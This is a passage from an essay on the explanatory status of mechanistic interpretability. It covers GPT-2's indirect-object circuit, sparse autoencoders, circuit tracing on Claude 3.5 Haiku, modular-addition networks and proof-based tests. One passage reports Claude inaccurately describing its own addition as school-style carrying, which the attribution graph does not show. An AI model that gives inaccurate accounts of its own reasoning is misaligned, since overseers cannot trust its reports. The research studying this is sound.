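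Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can still work despite imperfect self-repair. Researchers are trying to find out which parts of a model matter, and a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if their importance is underestimated. But Rushing and Nanda warn that researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline heads.

### Measuring the same circuit in other ways

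Miller and colleagues list six decisions that define an ablation experiment, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and what to replace the original activations with. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six decisions. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit preserves 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues measured this percentage again, changing how they ran the test or calculated the score.

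| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Patch in activations from a contrast sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more contrast sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

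The first change matters most for the claim because Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of specific connections at specific positions, and a test that ablates everything except those connections fits that description best. In that test the circuit's median score was well over 100%, so it usually favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues call this concerning, and suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had seen such a score.

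The last change is only a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that on two sentences the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} \approx 89\%$$

whereas calculating each percentage first gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 137.5\%$. Individual sentences varied widely in Miller and colleagues' tests, and a few scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Extreme scores arise easily when the model's own difference is close to zero, so they are not very informative. But the middle half of the scores was also spread over a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average, while on many single sentences it does not.

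Other choices affect which heads researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the model on altered sentences, restored one head's original activation at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They missed most of the Name Movers when they altered only the second "John", but almost every method detected all three Name Movers when they altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead.

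Zhang and Nanda also missed one of the Negative Name Movers when they measured probability instead of the logit difference. In the altered sentences, the original correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could not lower it by more than 0.03. This head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. They therefore recommend the logit difference. They also advise against altering sentences by adding random noise to the tokens, because this seems to disrupt the model's normal workings. With noise, a head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

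Zhang and Nanda's methods detected different heads, and gave conflicting results about whether one head helps or harms, but every head they detected was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This is fairly good evidence that the heads matter to the task and are not just artefacts of the method.

Miller and colleagues conclude, more radically, that the best circuit for a set of sentences is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. One reason they give is that different ablations test different tasks. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit has to include whatever produces that information. An ontic theorist can accept this, because two questions about one network can have two true answers. The same reply does not work for the number of contrast sentences or the order of averaging. Nobody chooses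 these to ask a different question, yet they change the score and could change which heads pass a threshold.

### From information to organisation

A single ablation result can support a weak claim or a strong one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for distinguishing these claims. They say a study can apply the principles in any order and return to them as results come in. The claims can still be ranked by strength, because each stronger claim about a piece of information or a part of the network presupposes the weaker ones.

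The weakest claim is that information is present in a network's activations. To support it, researchers only need to recover the information, for instance with a simple classifier. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. To support that, they must change or remove the information and observe the expected change downstream, as Wang and colleagues did when they reversed the S-Inhibition Heads' signals.

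A stronger claim is that a part has a particular role. Hu and colleagues argue that an ablation can't establish this, because the effect also reflects how the rest of the system reacts. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. To show that a part has a role, researchers should state the operation it performs and predict which quantities should change and which should stay the same. Wang and colleagues came close to this standard with the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. If these heads signal where the repeated name first occurred, altering the position should matter and altering only the name should not. Altering the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads, and altering the name had less than 8%.

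*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a summary of the circuit, written by OpenAI's model GPT-5, that shows how easily a reader can confuse these two claims. According to the summary, the S-Inhibition Heads "actively suppress" the repeated name's logit. This description is clear and fits the fact that the model does worse without them. But GPT-5 gave these heads the wrong role, even though they do matter. Wang and colleagues found that they act mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and that other heads have the strongest direct effects on the logits.

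The strongest claim is that the parts are organised in a certain way. Hu and colleagues illustrate the evidence it needs with experiments on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, it did not recover during the delay before the movement. The two results together showed that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither would have shown alone. In GPT-2 small, path patching gives good evidence for single links, such as the one from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries. But the circuit failed the completeness test, which is the one that compares many combined removals.

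Hu and colleagues add that the choice of parts is a hypothesis. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed roughly the same across training and model sizes while the components that implemented it changed. If the same holds for indirect object identification, the list of heads describes GPT-2 small, while the three-step rule may also describe other models.

### "We found the circuit"

The field's definitions allow both an ontic and an epistemic reading of a claim to have found a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs "responsible for performing a given task". It also defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that humans can understand. The first definition fits the ontic reading, since a network can contain a subgraph that nobody has noticed,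 and the second fits the epistemic reading because a translation doesn't exist until someone makes it.

On the ontic reading, Wang and colleagues assert that these 26 heads, connected in this way, produce the preference for the right name. The assertion can be false however clear and convincing the paper is, just as GPT-5's summary is false about the S-Inhibition Heads. If it is true, the model works by detecting repetition and should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. It did so in only 0.4% of cases when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports the account, although Wang and colleagues admit that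 someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

On the epistemic reading, they offer a representation of the network that is useful for some purposes and whose boundaries they partly chose, for example by setting a 2% threshold for backup heads. Williams and colleagues, who judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, could count the experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads in the circuit's favour. The failure on completeness still counts against it, because a representation that is badly wrong about what happens when a few heads are missing is a poor guide to interventions that remove them.

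The evidence supports the ontic wording for part of the claim. Three heads in GPT-2 small copy names into the output, and four others steer them away from the repeated name. The researchers chose the test sentences, but they found by experiment that reversing two signals reverses the model's answer. The evidence for the earlier heads is weaker, and the evidence overall does not show that these 26 heads are *the* circuit, even setting aside whether a different set could pass the same tests. A different threshold for backup heads would change the total, and Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backup heads makes no significant difference to how the circuit behaves. This is a good reason to treat the circuit's outer boundary as a convention.

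## Explanations that run through a substitute model

Wang and colleagues described GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads, which its designers built into it. But heads, like neurons, often have several unrelated roles, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Many researchers therefore train a second, more readable model to imitate part of the network, and look for explanations there. These explanations apply first to the substitute model, and researchers need further evidence to extend them to the network.

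### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites one activation at a time. Take the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token, and call this list *h*. The autoencoder first computes a list *z*, usually much longer, with one entry for each of its candidate features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function σ leaves most entries at zero and none below zero. The few features with a positive entry are "active", and the autoencoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

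$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has its own direction in activation space. $\hat{h}$ is a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's entry in *z*. The remainder, $h - \hat{h}$, is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for. Training makes the remainder small while limiting the number of active features, either with a penalty or by keeping only the *k* largest entries of *z*. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave their autoencoders 16,384 features and let 64 be active at once. The rebuilt activations captured 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, leaving 11% in the remainder.

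Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature has a meaning. The method assumes that every activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from one fixed list, whose length the researchers choose.

The number of features researchers give a sparse autoencoder can change which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, and needs two to represent a blue square. With nine features, it can have one for each combination and needs only one. Training rewards using fewer features per input, so the larger autoencoder tends to learn "blue square", even though the network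 represents blue and square separately.

### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder shows what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. For that purpose Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders. A transcoder reads the residual stream where a multilayer perceptron (MLP) would read it, and uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output. In the version that these Anthropic researchers built, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones:

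$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, and $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives the replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer model, the largest replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement might match it more often on ordinary text.

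Agreement on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted output, and add that difference back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces all the original's activations and its output exactly.

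This exact match is not evidence that the features are right. If an MLP outputs 5, the error term adds 1 when the transcoder predicts 4 and adds 5 when it predicts 0, so the match is exact either way. The adjusted model would get a perfect score in both cases on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of explanatory faithfulness.

Freezing attention makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. If a feature *s* has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature *t*, it contributes

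$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the contributions to *t* add up to its total input. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because the replacement model can't say what produced them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues say this typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They also score graphs for completeness, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes 0.70, and one with 27 nodes 0.58.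 The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a simpler diagram of the interesting parts. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour this last diagram accounts for, since it often omits "boring" but necessary features, such as those for "this is a math problem".

The graph also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt", a graph for the next word shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which a head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". A graph for the Mary sentence would have the same gap, because the S-Inhibition Heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend.

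Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using 30 million features. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, less than the 35% that Pafla and colleagues give in their account of Anthropic's work. The published cases come from these successes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, but *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced software that draws the graphs for models with public weights.

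Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing features inside that model. In Craver's terms, the graph is a how-possibly explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same perturbations to the replacement model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers.

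### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the clearest published case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when given "calc: 36+59=". To find out what the features in the graph respond to, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could therefore describe exactly how each feature behaves on these sums, which is rarely possible for features that respond to ordinary prose.

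The graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using a feature for adding something near 57, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit. Features for a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The paths then combine to give the answer. For example, if the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95 because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

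Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough features did the reverse. Some effects on other features follow automatically from the intervention itself, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. With the final 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths better than they support this explanation of the last digit.

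Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no carrying step. The researchers drew a new graph for the wording used in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that the text does not describe.

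Claude's reply would be a good explanation for a pupil who wanted to know how to add 36 and 59. As an account of what the network did, it correctly includes the step where 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but most of the rest is wrong. It is also far easier to follow than the graph, so an epistemic theorist can reject it only by requiring accuracy. People's reports of their own thinking can be unreliable in the same way. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which experts' attention often did not match the reasoning they reported.

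### Whether the features belong to the network

The case against Claude's reply depends on the features in the graph being real parts of how Haiku adds. For the lookup table there is an argument from the way networks compute. Before σ, a feature's or neuron's input is a sum of contributions, so the two numbers in an addition contribute separately. Writing *f*(*x*, *y*) for the total input when the problem is *x* + *y*, it follows that

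$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a unit responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because each makes 5. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate step is needed. This applies to both the model's own neurons and the transcoder's features, but it doesn't show that the network's intermediate step uses the same lookup table as the transcoder.

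Further evidence comes from other texts, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for 6 + 9 is active there when the model has to work out the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A feature invented to fit one set of sums would be unlikely to have this effect on a citation.

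This supports one feature, but not the idea that an autoencoder's features are the only correct list of the network's parts. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units don't divide into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. Their method, called stitching, inserts a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructs activations better, the feature added information it lacked; if it does worse, it already represented that information and now counts it twice. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

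To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the feature directions of existing ones. A feature for "Einstein" split into several others, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many features of large autoencoders were combinations of features like those in small ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce canonical units, and that people should choose a size to suit their task. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

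The transcoders in circuit tracing have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature responded to only some of the contexts. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers work around this by grouping features by hand in their diagrams, so a box labelled "say 'during'" would be partly their own work.

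Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders of the same size on the activations of layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random numbers with which training starts. They then checked each feature of one autoencoder for a match in each of the other 95. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

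Removing the stable features did far more damage than removing the unstable ones, both to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions of the next token. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Training for longer did not get rid of the unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% of the total. An older type of autoencoder had almost none, but it captured only 83% of the variance.

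Together, however, the unstable features occupy a region of activation space that has fewer dimensions than the region occupied by the stable ones and is much the same from run to run, so they are not just noise. Two autoencoders can divide this region into different directions without either being wrong. To test whether this could happen even when definite features exist, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the autoencoders found roughly the right plane.

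This result is compatible with the ontic view, because the artificial data contained 100 definite features, and the 20 that the method failed to find were still real. But the researchers put those features there, and nobody knows whether the unstable regions in GPT-2 contain individual features. Some of these regions may not divide into separate features. Leask and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. The circle lies in a plane, and no pair of axes in that plane is more correct than another. Hu and colleagues take the results on unstable features to suggest that an explanation can fail for individual features and still hold at a higher level.

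Readable labels do not help to determine which features are real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Language models still gave plausible descriptions of the features, although the transformers had learned nothing. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about its input word, so some of its activations correlate with particular words. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The descriptions could again score highly for predicting when features would be active, but few features reappeared from run to run.

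Stability therefore detects a failure that can't be seen from labels. But it can't prove that a feature belongs to the network, since every run of a method has the same biases. In the example of colours and shapes, every autoencoder with nine features might learn "blue square", because training rewards it each time. The feature would be stable and still not be one of the network's units. Interventions are better evidence, but they show only that a direction affects the output. Adding the "blue square" direction to an activation would make the network act as if it saw a blue square, whether it represents the colour and shape together or separately.

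### Error terms and pruned graphs as idealisations

Attribution graphs differ from the network in several ways, some of them intended. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in a model an idealisation if it is kept because it is useful. For example, a physicist calculating how fast a block slides down a ramp may assume no friction. Craver holds that an idealised model explains through what it represents accurately about the mechanism. On his view, the model of the block explains because it represents gravity and the slope accurately, and the false assumption only makes the calculation easier. Others, including Bokulich and the philosopher Will Fleisher, hold that a falsehood can itself help explain. Leaving out friction can show the reader that friction makes little difference to this block.

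An error term records exactly how far the transcoder's output was from the original model's, so it is not an idealisation. On Craver's view it marks a gap in a mechanism sketch. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. The graph matched every activation but explained very little, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes and nobody could trace what had activated the features for refusal.

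A diagram becomes an idealisation when it omits the error nodes and presents the features as a complete explanation. Craver would count only its remaining true connections as explanatory. For Fleisher and Bokulich, the omission could improve the explanation by directing attention to what matters. That defence works only if the omitted nodes have little effect on the answer, but they accounted for nearly all of the effect in the case of the scrambled request.

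Pruning is harder to judge. Removing nodes with no influence fits Craver's norm of relevance, but the usual settings also remove nodes with some influence to make the graph readable. Craver would count this as a loss of explanation, though perhaps one worth accepting. Whether the "boring" features are relevant depends on the explanandum. Features for "this is a math problem" help explain why Haiku gives a number at all, but not why it answers 95 instead of 94.

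When the graph for the acronym prompt shrank from 236 nodes to 55, its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so some of the missing nodes mattered. A defender of idealisation could say that the smaller graph explains better because a reader learns from it what can be ignored, but what the reader learns would be partly false. Readers could infer that the omitted nodes make no difference only if researchers set the threshold by what makes a difference to the answer, and researchers set it partly by what people can take in.

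The cross-layer design gives the defenders a better case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared their graph with one from transcoders that each cover a single layer. The single-layer graph had a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph reduced the seven steps to features in the first layer and did not show the reinforcement. If the original network contains that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism, as the researchers acknowledge, but it still shows at a glance that Copenhagen leads to Denmark. Craver would credit the graph only for showing that connection. Fleisher and Bokulich could also credit the simplification, provided that the reinforcement isn't what makes the model answer "Denmark". The researchers could check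 this by disrupting the reinforcement.

Oh proposes "bounded factivity", which requires an explanation to be true within limits that the explainer states openly. He is writing about models that scientists train to study the world and sets aside generative models such as Claude, but the condition applies to them too. It is hard to meet because researchers have to know where the limits are. Error terms show where a transcoder's outputs are wrong on a given prompt, but they can't show whether it produces correct outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even perfect predictions on the training data would not rule this out.

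## Rival explanations that experiments can tell apart

Researchers can test explanations more thoroughly in small networks, such as those that learn addition modulo *p*, than in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Addition modulo *p* means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *p*, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. The inputs *a* and *b* and the answer *c* all run from 0 to *p* − 1. With *p* = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against every one.

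### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out an algorithm from their weights. Each network treats numbers as angles. It places *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles for *a* and *b*, much as a clock hand that starts at 10 and moves on three hours ends at 1. Each possible answer *c* then gets the score

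$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. The scores for 3 + 4 are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

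The right answer leads by only 0.69, but a network can increase the lead by adding up the scores from several frequencies. If it also uses *k* = 2, the right answer scores 2 and every other answer scores −0.5. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies.

The formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. That improvement would be surprising if the network relied on something the explanation leaves out. They also tracked the angle-adding part through training and found that it developed gradually, before the network suddenly began to get new sums right.

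*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this kind of analysis as recovering "the learned algorithm". That description is fair for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, but other networks learn to add modulo *p* in a different way.

### Averaging points

To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, because

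$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A transformer can use attention for this multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant and so could not help it multiply. Both learned to add modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and argue that the network with constant attention uses a different one, the "pizza".

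A pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. In the example with *p* = 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is at 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, is at 72° and only 0.31 from the centre. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and each possible answer has its own line. To find the line without regard to the side, the network needs only absolute values. It can compute these with ReLU, a common choice for the function σ that turns negative numbers into zero. The score is now

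$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 5, both algorithms output 2 for 3 + 4 and for 0 + 2. The clock algorithm gives this correct answer a score of 1 both times, but the pizza algorithm gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to determine which algorithm each network uses. In the network with constant attention, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network also failed completely for certain values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza algorithm should when the midpoint is close to the centre. The accuracy of the standard transformer did not depend on *a* − *b* in this test.

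Another test measured how the logits respond to small changes in the two input points. Moving either point by the same amount has the same effect if the network only averages them, but the effects generally differ if it multiplies their coordinates. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the standard transformer 0.33.

Measurements showed that the clock algorithm is a false explanation of the network with constant attention, as an ontic theorist would expect. It would have been a satisfying explanation, because it is easy to follow, gives the right answer to every sum, and even explains three quarters of the variance in that network's logits on one circle. An epistemic theorist who requires accuracy would also reject it.

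Neither algorithm describes every network. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention a network could use, they found a sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas, and signs that some networks combine the two. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged numbers in near-perfect circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis. The clock formula also doesn't perfectly describe the standard transformer. With one circle isolated, the right answer's logit varied with *a* + *b*, although according to the formula it should be constant. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step of the computation is imprecise.

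### Networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo *p* forms a group, roughly a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them in a way that can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers have trained small networks to output that single shuffle for a given pair, and three teams have given different accounts of how the networks do it.

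Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any group. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to every shuffle *a*, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two shuffles. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

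$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The right answer always gets the highest score. For addition modulo *p*, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, scores from two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. When they removed the part of the activations that matched the product ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) in one of these representations, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.8 or so that random guessing would give.

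Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it works in a completely different way. On their account, a typical neuron detects whether a certain card ends up in a certain place. It receives one number that depends on where the first shuffle puts the card, and another that depends on which place the second shuffle moves to the target. The numbers cancel exactly when these two places are the same, which means the card has reached the target. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. The set of all shuffles that put a given card in a given place is called a coset, and other neurons use other kinds of coset.

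Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits their own account equally well. For example, a network that counts how many cosets two shuffles share will produce logits that correlate with the matrix scores.

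They also tested a surprising prediction that follows from the coset account but not from the matrix account. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a neuron misses some of the cases in which the card is in the wrong place. If the coset account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network even without further training. When they made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

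### Proofs as tests of explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not work out how the neurons combine. In the networks they studied, the matrices rearrange a small set of points. Among multidimensional representations of five-card shuffles, the one learned most often has five such points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons.

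This account explains why networks learn one representation far more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The rarer representation needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to use it to prove that the networks are accurate. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. For the shuffling networks, a program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that lead could shrink because the real network differs from the idealised one. If the lead is 5 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must get the pair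 right. If it could shrink by 6, the program can't guarantee anything for that pair. The share of pairs with a guarantee is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

Researchers could run the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so a proof is useful only if it takes less work. The idealised network in Wu and colleagues' account treats all pairs alike, so running it once checks it for every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. A complete list of weights does poorly by this measure, whether or not anyone can follow it, because a program can use it to calculate the exact accuracy only by running every pair.

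Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running a network on every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proofs from their account took 0.75 seconds. For 45 of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. For about half it guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks deviated from the account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network.

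Wu and colleagues do not treat this 0% as a refutation. There is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof, and they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions in doing so for the coset account. All their networks show the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues reported. But when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account says, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore give the account only weak support, although different results could have counted strongly against it.

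In Craver's terms, the two earlier accounts are best seen as mechanism sketches. Each described a real pattern in the neurons, but neither described enough of how the neurons are organised to show why the network gets the right answer. An ontic theorist can welcome the proofs because their guarantees depend on the network's actual weights, not on how convincing the explanation is. However, the proofs guarantee only that the outputs are right. They support the account of the mechanism indirectly, because it is hard to see how such short proofs could succeed if the account were badly wrong.

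The proofs don't measure whether people can understand an explanation, which also matters to an epistemic theorist. A computer checks them, and even a short proof may be unintelligible to people. The idea that neurons check where cards end up is much easier to grasp than an account based on points on a four-dimensional sphere. A teacher could reasonably start with it, as long as students don't take it for the full mechanism. The proof method is also hard to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that small errors with no clear pattern build up through the calculation and weaken the guarantee.

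### When two networks share an explanation

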